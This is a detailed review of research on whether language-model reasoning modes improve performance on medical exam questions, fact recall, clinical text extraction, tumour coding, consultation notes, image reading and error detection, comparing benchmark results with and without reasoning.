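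Bazoge compared three pairs of models to measure the gain from reasoning on each kind of question, which is more relevant here than which kind is harder. The third pair is Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and a version of it that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning text. Each cell gives the score without reasoning, then with it.

| Pair | Multiple choice, recall | Multiple choice, multi-step | Open-ended, recall | Open-ended, multi-step |
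|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o3 | 65.0 → 74.8 | 54.6 → 70.6 | 77.4 → 87.4 | 63.8 → 79.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 66.2 → 69.1 | 58.7 → 63.8 | 60.4 → 80.3 | 47.4 → 70.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 46.6 → 46.0 | 38.3 → 49.2 | 53.3 → 73.2 | 43.8 → 61.3 |
| Average gain in points | 4.0 | 10.7 | 16.6 | 18.8 |

In multiple choice, the gain on multi-step questions is more than two and a half times the gain on recall questions, which fits the argument. But in open-ended questions the two gains are nearly equal, and the gain on recall questions is four times as large as in multiple choice. A list of options can help a model retrieve a fact that it would not produce unprompted, so reasoning may have less left to retrieve.

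Other differences between the two formats may contribute. Bazoge removed a multiple-choice question from the test set if any of three small models answered it correctly, but did not filter the open-ended questions this way. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, graded the open-ended answers from 1 to 10. DeepSeek-V3 also did oddly badly on the open-ended questions, finishing behind Qwen2.5-72B, which it had beaten by 17 points in multiple choice. Some of the 20-point gain from V3 to R1 may therefore reflect a weak result for V3.

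The classifier group's own results don't fit the argument either. Thapa and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to answer directly and then to work step by step. Working step by step raised its accuracy from 48.4% to 56.9% on recall questions and from 36.0% to 40.7% on multi-step ones. The gain was almost twice as large on recall questions, which should have benefited least if the argument were right. This is only indirect evidence about reasoning modes, because it comes from chain-of-thought prompting in a 2024 model, but the recall gain is far outside the margin of error of about one point.

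The group also trained the same Llama model on m23k, a set of medical questions, once with only the answers and once with the answers and written-out reasoning. Adding the reasoning raised scores by 8.0 points on recall questions and 8.8 on multi-step ones. With two other training sets, it raised scores only a little or lowered them, so the quality of the reasoning text matters a good deal.

### Difficulty and question type

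The argument tends to treat difficult questions and multi-step questions as the same thing. *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) helps somewhat to distinguish them. The researchers tested ten models on eight medical question sets and kept 862 questions that fewer than half of the models answered correctly. They also separated MedXpertQA's recall questions from its multi-step questions.

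The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1 on complete test sets and on the hard questions taken from them.

| Test | All questions, V3 → R1 | Gain | Hard questions, V3 → R1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 79.1 → 91.8 | +12.7 | 16.1 → 47.1 | +31.0 |
| MedMCQA | 74.4 → 82.2 | +7.8 | 19.0 → 30.9 | +11.9 |
| PubMedQA | 73.7 → 75.7 | +2.0 | 12.2 → 12.7 | +0.5 |
| MedXpertQA, recall | 23.3 → 37.7 | +14.4 | 9.0 → 26.3 | +17.3 |
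| MedXpertQA, multi-step | 19.0 → 37.4 | +18.4 | 6.0 → 25.1 | +19.1 |

R1's advantage is much larger on the hard MedQA questions than on MedQA as a whole, but the way Shao and colleagues chose the hard questions exaggerates the difference. Three of their ten models were reasoning models. If only those three answer a question correctly, 30% of the models are right and the question enters the hard set. If only the other seven answer correctly, 70% are right and the question stays out. The filter therefore selects questions that ordinary models fail, including some that mislead them. On the hard questions from MedExQA, a four-option test, GPT-4o-mini scored 4.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

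The complete sets don't have this problem, and in MedXpertQA R1's gain on recall questions is not much smaller than its gain on multi-step ones. MedXpertQA excludes easy questions, so even its recall questions are difficult, and R1 seems to gain a lot on difficult questions of both kinds. OpenAI's models fit the argument better. On the hard MedXpertQA questions, o3-mini beat GPT-4o by 18.3 points on multi-step questions and by 9.1 on recall, but each of those sets has only 100 questions and the two are not versions of the same model.

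Shao and colleagues also had four medical students rate how much reasoning 180 questions required, from one to five. The hard questions got more fours and fives than a sample of ordinary ones. This is good evidence that difficulty and depth of reasoning are correlated in these tests, which makes them easy to confuse.

In a small radiology study, reasoning models had a smaller lead over conventional models on complex questions than on straightforward ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the gain were confined to difficult questions. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning vs. conventional large language models for BI-RADS educational questions answering*, used 49 questions from the handbook of BI-RADS, the standard system for reporting breast scans. Three radiologists, who didn't know which model had written each answer, scored the answers from 1 to 5. On straightforward questions,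 the reasoning models, o1 and R1, had a median score of 4.0, against 2.7 for six conventional models. On eight questions that required combining several circumstances, the medians were 2.7 and 2.3.

Both reasoning models often applied a BI-RADS rule without checking whether it fitted the case. For example, they assigned a category to swollen lymph nodes in the armpit without considering whether one side or both were affected. Eight questions are too few for a firm conclusion, and the difference between the two leads was not statistically significant (P = 0.25). Fuller explanations also scored higher on the scale, which may help models that write at length. Still, a reasoning mode didn't prevent these errors on the kind of question that is supposed to need it most.

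### Whether reasoning can retrieve a fact

The second step of the argument treats knowledge as all or nothing. Work from 2026 on general knowledge suggests that it isn't. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but can't find. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on each in two ways:

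- **Storage.** The model gets the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears and has to supply it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. If it is right more than half the time, it has stored the fact.
- **Recall.** The model has to answer four separate questions about the fact, without the passage. Two of them follow the order of the original text and two reverse it. For instance, one could ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, and the reverse would ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

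The strongest models, from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning and still missed 11–12% with it. In models with a trained reasoning mode, turning it on recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that direct answers had missed. It recovered at most about 20% of the facts the models had not stored, and they may have inferred or guessed some of these.

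Reasoning helped most on rare facts and reverse questions. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for facts from little-read Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for facts from popular ones. In multiple choice, the models did no worse on reverse questions than on ordinary ones, which suggests that they recognized answers they couldn't produce.

This may matter in medicine, because textbooks usually name a disease and then list its signs, while exam questions list the signs and ask for the disease. Rare diseases also resemble the little-read pages. But Calderon and colleagues tested only facts from Wikipedia, and none of these studies measured how many medical facts a model has stored but cannot recall. The larger recall gains on MediQAl's open-ended questions would be expected if there were many such facts.

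### How extra text could help recall

Recalling a single fact doesn't require intermediate steps, so it is odd that reasoning helps. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two explanations. It compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, mostly on single-fact questions, and gave each model up to 100 attempts at each question.

They tried so many times because a single attempt can't distinguish a fact that is out of reach from one that is merely unlikely to come up. If the chance of a right answer is *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one right answer in *k* attempts is

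$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model with a 5% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt will almost certainly do so at least once in 100 attempts, while a model with a 0.1% chance per attempt has less than a 10% chance of doing so. Reasoning raised the probability of at least one correct answer for all three models, and the gain often grew with the number of attempts. In some cases this probability was nearly twice as high with reasoning as without it. Reasoning therefore made some correct answers likely that the models had almost no chance of giving before.

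The first explanation is that generating longer text gives the model more computation, which helps whatever the text contains. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with reasoning off, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second set, EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the length of the text mattered. The benefit stopped growing at about 2,000 tokens on SimpleQA-Verified and then shrank.

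Meaningless text never did as well as real reasoning, which led to the second explanation. While reasoning, a model often writes down facts related to the question, and these may make it more likely to produce the right answer. The researchers call this factual priming. To test it, they extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, deleted any that gave the answer away, and gave the rest to the same model with reasoning off. The model did considerably better than with meaningless text of similar length. In one case, it couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but it could after seeing a list of the other nine.

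A medical question could work the same way. A model that can't immediately name the enzyme missing in a rare disease may recall it after writing down the pathway, the substance that builds up and the related diseases. No medical study in this group has run the experiment with meaningless text, so this remains a guess.

Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether complex questions gain more from reasoning by splitting SimpleQA-Verified into simple questions and those labeled as needing reasoning or several steps. They found no evidence that reasoning helps more on the complex ones, though only about a tenth of the questions were complex and the uncertainty was large. Less capable models gained more from reasoning than stronger ones, which had less trouble recalling facts directly. This fits the small gains of the best models on MedQA, where they already answer most questions correctly.

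Training may also leave some of this ability unused. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling four reasoning models to think step by step slightly raised their scores on trivia-style questions but not on mathematics. The researchers suspect that training on problems such as mathematics teaches models to reason well about those problems but less well when recalling facts.

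### What switching reasoning on did to invented answers

A wrong fact stated with confidence can do more harm than "I don't know", so the rate of such errors matters as well as accuracy. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) measured both in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They tested 14 models without web access on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions from which SimpleQA-Verified comes, and on FRAMES. FRAMES questions combine several facts, for example by asking which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. Most models were told to answer only if they were sure.

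Six of the models could run with reasoning off or nearly off. The table gives their SimpleQA results as percentages of all questions. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of attempted answers that were right.

| Model | Right, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Right among attempted, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 45 → 74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 15 → 35 |
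| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 30 → 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 38 → 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 5 → 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 8 → 9 |

The gains Zhao and colleagues report are in percentage points, though they write them with a percent sign. GPT-5's "21.3%" gain is a rise from 20.1% to 41.4%, which is more than a doubling.

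Reasoning clearly improved GPT-5's recall, since it gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave more right answers, but mainly because it attempted many more questions. About two thirds of its attempts were wrong in either mode. The two small Qwen models gave no more right answers with reasoning, but they gave fewer wrong ones because they declined to answer more often. These models probably never stored most of the facts, and a clinic that runs a small model on its own machine could run into the same limit.

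On FRAMES, all six models got more questions right with reasoning on. The average gain was 18.7 points, compared with 6.7 on SimpleQA. GPT-5 gained 50 points on FRAMES, partly because it had declined 75% of the questions at its lowest effort. Without GPT-5, the average gains are 12.4 points on FRAMES and 3.7 on SimpleQA. So the argument is right that reasoning helps more when facts have to be combined, though some models also gain on single facts.

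### What longer reasoning did

Making the models reason for longer helped much less than turning reasoning on. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 gained a few points on FRAMES from low to medium effort and nothing more at high effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro were partial exceptions, since both gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when the thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The smaller budget had often cut their reasoning short, and raising the budget to 2,048 tokens added nothing.

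Wrong answers often became more common as models reasoned more. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, the share rose by 25 points between low and high effort, and 95% of the new mistakes were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Grok-3 mini made fewer mistakes at high effort, mostly because it declined more questions.

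The reasoning text of gpt-oss-20b shows how this can happen. Asked when a researcher received an honor, the model first wrote "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and finally expressed fair confidence in 2005, which was wrong. When the model answered a SimpleQA question incorrectly, its final answer first appeared 46% of the way through its reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. Much of the additional text therefore supported a guess that the model had already made.

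Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why more text can't help indefinitely. Let *A* be the right answer to a question *c*, *M* the trained model, *T* everything the model writes and *R* its final answer. Write *I*(*A*; *X* | *c*) for the amount of information, in bits, that *X* carries about the right answer. If the model can't look anything up, then

$$I(A; R \mid c) \le I(A; T \mid c) \le I(A; M \mid c).$$

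The text comes entirely from the model, so it can't contain more information about the answer than the model does. If there are *m* equally likely answers, the chance of error is at least

$$1 - \frac{I(A; M \mid c) + 1}{\log_2 m}.$$

For a fact that the model never saw, with 1,024 possible answers, the lower bound on the error rate is 1 − 1/10, or 90%, however long the model reasons. The bound is much looser in multiple choice. With four options it is only 50%, although guessing would be wrong 75% of the time.

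This proves the second step of the argument for facts that the model never learned, but not for facts that it learned and can't easily recall. The proof also assumes that the answer can't be worked out from other facts, which is true of a stranger's birthday but less often true in medicine. A model that has learned that a drug blocks the heart's beta receptors can work out that the drug slows the pulse, even if it never read that it does.

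Zhao and colleagues found that longer reasoning became useful again when the model could look things up. On a set of difficult research questions, GPT-5 mini with a search tool improved from 41.2% to 53.0% correct as it reasoned for longer, and its wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly twenty times as many reasoning tokens left its accuracy unchanged and raised its rate of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

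Invented facts inside the reasoning also lower the chance of a right answer. Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning against a web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, the model answered correctly 41.4% of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were correct and 26.4% of the time when at least one was wrong. Part of this difference arises because hard questions cause both invented facts and wrong answers. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, a smaller effect remained. Keeping only the attempts whose facts were all correct raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%.

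Thapa and colleagues tested something similar on medical questions by starting the model's reply with a wrong answer and a remark that it wasn't sure and should think more. MedReason-8B, a small model trained on medical reasoning, fell from 50.4% to 24.4% correct, largely because it repeated the suggested answer. But OpenAI's o4-mini scored 74.4% without the false start and 74.3% with it. When the group mixed similar false starts into a quarter of the training examples for its own Llama model, the relative loss in accuracy shrank from 19.3% to 4.9%.

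## The case that reasoning modes fail outside exam questions

Much of the work hospitals want language models to do is very different from answering exam questions. A model may have to extract every drug and dose from a discharge letter, or turn a recorded consultation into a note. The source already contains the information, and the answer has to match it closely. Sceptics argue that reasoning adds little to such work and may do harm, because every extra sentence is another chance to lose a detail or invent one.

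### Ninety-five models on clinical text

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study on the sceptics' side, *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*. They tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using text from patient records, case reports and online consultations. The tasks include classifying a text (for instance by diagnosis), extracting every event of some kind along with its details, answering questions and writing summaries.

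Each task has a score between 0 and 100. Classification tasks use accuracy. Extraction tasks use F1, which combines precision (the share of the listed items that are right) and recall (the share of the right items that the model listed). Free-text tasks use the overlap in words and phrases between the model's answer and a reference answer. A model's overall score is the plain average over all 87 tasks.

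Every model did every task twice, once with a prompt that asked for the answer alone and forbade any explanation, and once with a prompt that told it to work step by step and give a detailed analysis before its answer. With the second prompt, 82 of the 95 models scored lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of them, fell from 44.8 to 43.3, and GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7. The 13 models that improved gained at most 2.2 points. The result didn't depend on one wording. Across five pairs of prompts tested on four open-weight models, each model lost an average of 2.0 to 3.1 points.

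Wu and colleagues also conclude that weaker models lose more, but this is true only in percentage terms. The weakest fifth of the models lost about 10% of their score on average, and the strongest fifth about 6%. In points, the strongest fifth lost more, about 2.4 against 1.7, because the weakest models started with much lower scores. A hospital therefore can't count on a better model to avoid the loss.

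### What goes wrong in the written reasoning

To look for causes in the reasoning itself, the researchers took four models, sorted their answers to each task by the length of the reasoning, split them into ten equal groups and compared each group with the direct answers to the same items. The loss grew with the length of the reasoning. For GPT-4o, the relative loss rose from about 5% in the groups with the shortest reasoning to about 15% in those with the longest. Models write more when an item is hard, and direct answers were also worse on those items, but their performance dropped much less. This is still a correlation, and it doesn't show that shortening the reasoning would recover the lost points.

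A second analysis measured how closely the reasoning kept to the source text. A program extracted the medical concepts from the text, *C*<sub>x</sub>, and from the reasoning, *C*<sub>r</sub>, and computed two ratios:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|C_r \cap C_x|}{|C_r \cup C_x|}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|C_r \cap C_x|}{|C_x|}.$$

Scores rose and the loss from reasoning shrank as either overlap or coverage increased. Overlap is the number of concepts that the note and the reasoning share, divided by the number that appear in either. Coverage is the fraction of the note's concepts that the reasoning mentions. If a note mentions ten concepts and the reasoning mentions eight, six of them from the note, the overlap is 0.5 and the coverage is 0.6. Reasoning that led to wrong answers also contained more numbers, units and laboratory abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count, than reasoning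 that led to right answers.

OpenAI's o3 model checked the reasoning of four models on three hard tasks. One task was to predict whether a patient would die, and the other two were to make a diagnosis. o3 looked for omitted facts, unfinished arguments, and claims that neither the record nor medical knowledge supported.

| Share of responses with | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | Me-LLaMA-70B |
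|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 7.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| Omissions | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 87.8% |
| Unfinished arguments | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.8% |

The paper lists made-up information and omissions as the main failures, but omissions were common only in Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained mostly on question answering. The three general models rarely left out anything important, and their usual error was adding something. One recurring mistake was treating a patient's past condition as current. A clinical expert confirmed at least 97% of the errors that o3 flagged in a sample of 200 responses, but this check doesn't show how many errors o3 missed.

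These rates matter even when the final answer is right, because one benefit of written reasoning is that a doctor can use it to check the answer. On these tasks, the doctor would have encountered an unsupported claim in about one in thirteen GPT-4o responses and about one in four responses from the two large open-weight models.

Some of the lost points may come from badly formatted answers. For the analysis of concepts, the group kept only models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time when told to reason, so some models evidently fell short. A model that reasons at length but gives its answer in the wrong format probably loses the point, even if the answer is correct.

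### A prompt is not a reasoning mode

The main objection to using this study against reasoning modes is that it tested chain-of-thought prompting instead of a trained mode. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason before answering even when the prompt forbids an explanation, so R1's loss of 2.1 points measures the effect of asking for a second analysis on top of the first. When asked for the answer alone, R1 tied with GPT-4o for second place among the 95 models.

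The study's full results provide a better test because they list Alibaba's Qwen3 models separately with the reasoning mode on and off, each with both prompts. Some of the scores below are calculated from the reported score for the other prompt and the reported difference between the two.

| Qwen3 model | Mode off, answer only | Mode off, step-by-step prompt | Mode on, answer only | Mode on, step-by-step prompt |
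|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235B-A22B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |
| 32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| 30B-A3B | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| 14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| 8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| 4B | 33.3 | 33.2 | 38.5 | 37.0 |

With the answer-only prompt, turning on the reasoning mode raised all six models' scores by 1.7 to 6.1 points. The two smallest Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters, gained about 4 and 5 points. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so even the smallest gain is probably real. The step-by-step prompt lowered the score in 11 of the 12 comparisons in the table.

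On the same 87 tasks, reasoning that the model was trained to do helped, while reasoning on request mostly hurt. The step-by-step prompt lowered the 32B model's score by about 6.5 points whether the mode was on or off, which suggests that the problem is more with the long reply, perhaps its format, than with the reasoning. This complicates the sceptics' case, because the study they can cite most readily also contains some of the broadest evidence that reasoning modes help with clinical text. However, the scores are averages over very different tasks, so an overall gain of 4 points could include losses on some of them. Testing single tasks with the mode on and off is a better way to find such losses.

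### Codes for German tumour diagnoses

German hospitals must report tumours using standard codes, such as C34.2 for cancer in the middle lobe of the lung. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding*, Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues (2025) tested whether open-weight models could assign these codes to 2,024 short diagnosis descriptions from the University Medical Center Mainz. They counted an answer as exact if the whole code was right and as partly right if the first three characters were. For C34.2, those characters identify the lung but not the lobe.

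With reasoning off, the study's three Qwen3 models (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) gave the exact code in only 7% to 17% of their valid answers and the right three characters in 50% to 68%. Turning reasoning on often lowered exact accuracy. It slightly raised three-character accuracy and did not generally reduce the share of malformed codes.

This pattern is plausible for a task that depends on memorized labels. Working through a description can lead a model to "lung" and then to C34, but the digit for the middle lobe is a convention that can't be worked out from knowledge of lungs. Reasoning can sometimes help a model recall a fact by bringing up related ones, as in the general-knowledge experiments, but a code has few related facts.

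Teaching the models the codes did help. After training on more than 500,000 question-and-answer pairs built from public coding catalogues, the same three Qwen3 models gave the exact code 43% to 49% of the time. Reviewers judged that only 70 of 100 sampled descriptions contained enough information to determine the full code, so perfect accuracy was out of reach.

The study is better evidence that reasoning didn't help than that it did harm. Lenz and colleagues ran the reasoning mode, which was far slower, on only a tenth of the test data, or about 200 descriptions. If a model gets 15% of 200 right, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a small fall could easily be due to chance. The two modes also used different settings. With reasoning off, the models always picked the most probable token, but with reasoning on they picked with some randomness, as Alibaba recommends.

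The study also couldn't test reasoning in the models that had learned the codes. Its training examples had empty reasoning sections, so the trained models stopped reasoning altogether.

### Turning a consultation into a note

Doctors often write up a visit as a SOAP note, which has four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), what the doctor observes or measures (objective), the assessment and the plan. Writing one from a transcript mostly means selecting and condensing. A plausible but invented detail is dangerous because it enters the patient's record.

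Faisal (2026), in *When Reasoning Hurts*, tested three models on this task. Each model wrote every note with its reasoning mode off and on, and in each mode with and without an example note to imitate. The study used each developer's own switch to control the mode, and no prompt asked for step-by-step work, so the comparison avoids the main objection to the study of clinical text. The 326 test conversations were 250 synthetic dialogues, 66 role-played visits and 10 mock consultations from a set called PriMock57.

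The main score averages seven automatic measures of how similar a note is to a reference note. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma-4-E4B, also graded each note from 1 to 5 after reading the conversation and the reference. The table shows the results with reasoning off, then on. The 1-to-5 grades are for notes written without an example.

| Model | Similarity, no example | Similarity, with example | Grade from GPT-5.4 mini | Grade from Gemma-4-E4B |
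|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.515 → 0.454 | 0.527 → 0.484 | 4.10 → 3.28 | 4.70 → 3.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.506 → 0.500 | 0.521 → 0.512 | 3.99 → 3.97 | 4.50 → 4.56 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.498 → 0.494 | 0.517 → 0.506 | 3.95 → 3.93 | 4.38 → 4.50 |

With reasoning, GPT-5.4 fell from best to worst of the three models on every measure in the table. The other two models hardly changed, and one of the two judges preferred the notes they wrote with reasoning. Faisal concludes that reasoning can substantially harm this kind of writing, but the evidence for substantial harm comes from one model, and the size of that harm depends on how the study combines the three sources.

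All three sources count equally in the table, so the ten PriMock57 consultations have as much weight as the 250 synthetic dialogues. GPT-5.4 did worst on those ten, where its grade from GPT-5.4 mini fell from 4.1 to 2.5, compared with a fall from 4.08 to 3.77 on the synthetic set. Counting every conversation equally roughly halves GPT-5.4's loss, from 0.82 to 0.40 with one judge and from 1.08 to 0.49 with the other, but the loss is still clear.

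The margin of error around GPT-5.4's similarity score was also about four times as wide with reasoning on, which suggests that some notes went badly wrong while many were nearly as good as before. The instructions may have contributed. They included a rule against inferring anything that the conversation didn't state, and reasoning about this rule might have led the model to leave out findings that the reference note included. Nobody has checked this explanation, and no clinician graded the notes.

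Vals AI's public leaderboard, *MedScribe* (2026), gives a broader view of the same task. It scores models' notes against checklists that medical scribes and a physician assistant wrote for 100 synthetic conversations based on real notes. As of November 2026, it listed ten models both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.74 | 86.13 | −0.61 |
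| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.52 | 84.10 | −0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.25 | 85.32 | +2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (July) | 82.87 | 82.98 | +0.11 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 79.72 | 81.63 | +1.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September) | 77.95 | 78.50 | +0.55 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.46 | 78.73 | +1.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (September) | 75.82 | 66.88 | −8.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.41 | 69.35 | −3.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 71.75 | 73.90 | +2.15 |

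Six models did slightly better with reasoning and four did worse, and the average change was −0.5 points. Without Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the average is +0.4. The two Gemini 2.5 Flash versions used about the same number of tokens in both modes, so they probably did little extra reasoning. Their near-zero differences are therefore weak evidence about its effect. Most of the other differences are small enough to be due to chance, since there are only 100 conversations and the automatic judge agreed with the majority of human graders on about 80% of the points they checked.

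The leaderboard somewhat supports the result for GPT-5.4. At its highest reasoning effort, the model scored 77.55%, well below the older GPT-5.1 (88.09%) and GPT-5.2 (84.39%) and barely above GPT-5.4 Nano, a much cheaper version. Vals AI lists no run of GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, so its low score could have a cause other than reasoning. Together, the two sources suggest that reasoning usually makes little difference to the quality of a note but occasionally, in particular models, makes it much worse.

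### Reading scans

Reasoning about medical images is also limited by what the model detects in them. A model that misses a shadow on a chest X-ray can't find it by writing about the picture. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared two models that accept images, ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on and off. Several of the researchers work at ByteDance.

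The first two tasks used about 2,200 yes-or-no and open-ended questions on radiology images. The other two used 2,000 images, with their published captions as the reference. For one, the researchers counted how many medical concepts from the published caption the model mentioned. For the other, a language model rated how closely the model's whole caption matched the published one in meaning.

| Task | Seed1.5-VL, off → on | Gemini 2.5 Flash, off → on |
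|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 75.87 → 76.03 | 72.12 → 72.93 |
| Open-ended questions | 51.47 → 51.57 | 46.72 → 46.15 |
| Naming concepts | 46.32 → 47.42 | 46.63 → 47.57 |
| Writing a caption | 36.50 → 37.78 | 34.68 → 37.12 |

No score on the questions changed by more than one point, which is less than the standard error of a score on 1,000 to 1,200 questions. The gains on the caption tasks are larger but still modest. Hong and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning starts to help as tasks become more complex, which is possible. But the judge that rated the captions matched human assessments only 70% of the time, and the best caption score was below 40, so a gain of 2.4 points wouldn't make the captions usable.

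The amount of reasoning depended on the model as well as the difficulty of the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an average of 381 reasoning tokens for a yes-or-no question and 1,168 for naming concepts, while Seed1.5-VL wrote 75 and 106 on the same tasks. When the researchers told Seed1.5-VL to think carefully before writing a caption and not to overlook details, its average rose only to about 142. Seed1.5-VL may have reasoned too little for the mode to make much difference.

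### Consistency and willingness to decline

A tool that gives different answers to the same question is hard to trust, even if its average accuracy is good. Hong and colleagues asked the models each yes-or-no question three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer all three times on 87.08% of the questions with reasoning off, but on only 78.27% with reasoning on, although its accuracy was almost the same. For Seed1.5-VL, the figure fell only from 92.53% to 91.69%.

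The difference between the two models is consistent with how much they reasoned. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about five times as much reasoning per question as Seed1.5-VL. Both picked their tokens with the same degree of randomness, and each reasoning token is another chance for two runs to diverge. Two models are too few to confirm this explanation, but a clinic that turns reasoning on should at least check whether the model gives the same answer to a repeated question.

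*Knowing When to Abstain* tests a related skill, recognizing when not to answer. It uses four versions of exam questions: the original, one with an added option to decline, one from which GPT-4.1 mini had removed details essential to the answer, and one with both changes. A careful model should decline far more often when essential details are missing.

To measure uncertainty as well as answers, *Knowing When to Abstain* used conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's probabilities into a set of options it can't rule out. If the model gives option *y* the probability *f*(*y*), the simpler of the paper's two scores is 1 − *f*(*y*), and the set contains every option whose score is at most a threshold *q*:

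$$C = \{\, y : 1 - f(y) \le q \,\}.$$

The researchers used 30% of the questions to choose *q* so that the set would contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. If *q* is 0.8, for example, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the set contains the first two. A larger set means greater uncertainty.

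Giving the models the option to decline increased their uncertainty much more than removing essential details did. Chain-of-thought prompting had little effect on accuracy or on how often the models declined, and it sometimes raised their uncertainty without making them better at declining. So the choices the prompt offers seem to matter more than whether the model reasons.

The evidence on reasoning modes is mixed. With reasoning on, the Qwen models in this test were a little less likely to decline to answer, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that two small Qwen models declined single-fact questions more often. Their prompt told most models to answer only if they were sure, which may explain part of the difference. Neither study involved real patients, whose descriptions often lack the detail that matters most.

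### Finding an error in a patient's case

Reasoning clearly helps on one test outside the usual exam format. *MEDRECT* (Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa, 2025) gives models short patient descriptions, about half of which contain a single medical error. In one, a young man who struggles to tell light blue from pink gets a test of binocular vision instead of a colour vision test. The model has to decide whether there is an error and, if so, find the sentence and correct it. The test has 663 descriptions in Japanese and 458 in English.

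The researchers ran Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off and told it to output only the result.

| Measure | Japanese, off → on | English, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting whether there is an error (F1) | 0.637 → 0.723 | 0.704 → 0.740 |
| Identifying the wrong sentence (% correct) | 48.0 → 72.5 | 73.3 → 83.5 |

The detection scores are less impressive than they look. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

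$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

In the Japanese set, 367 of the 663 descriptions contain an error. A program that flagged every description would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.554, giving an F1 of 0.713. Qwen3-32B scored 0.723 with reasoning, barely above that baseline, and scored below it without reasoning.

Identifying the sentence that contains the error is harder to do by guessing. In the Japanese set, reasoning raised the number of correctly located errors from about 176 to about 266 out of 367, a gain of 24.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17.5 to 31.7). The gain in English was 10.3 points (4.9 to 15.6). Chance is very unlikely to explain either gain.

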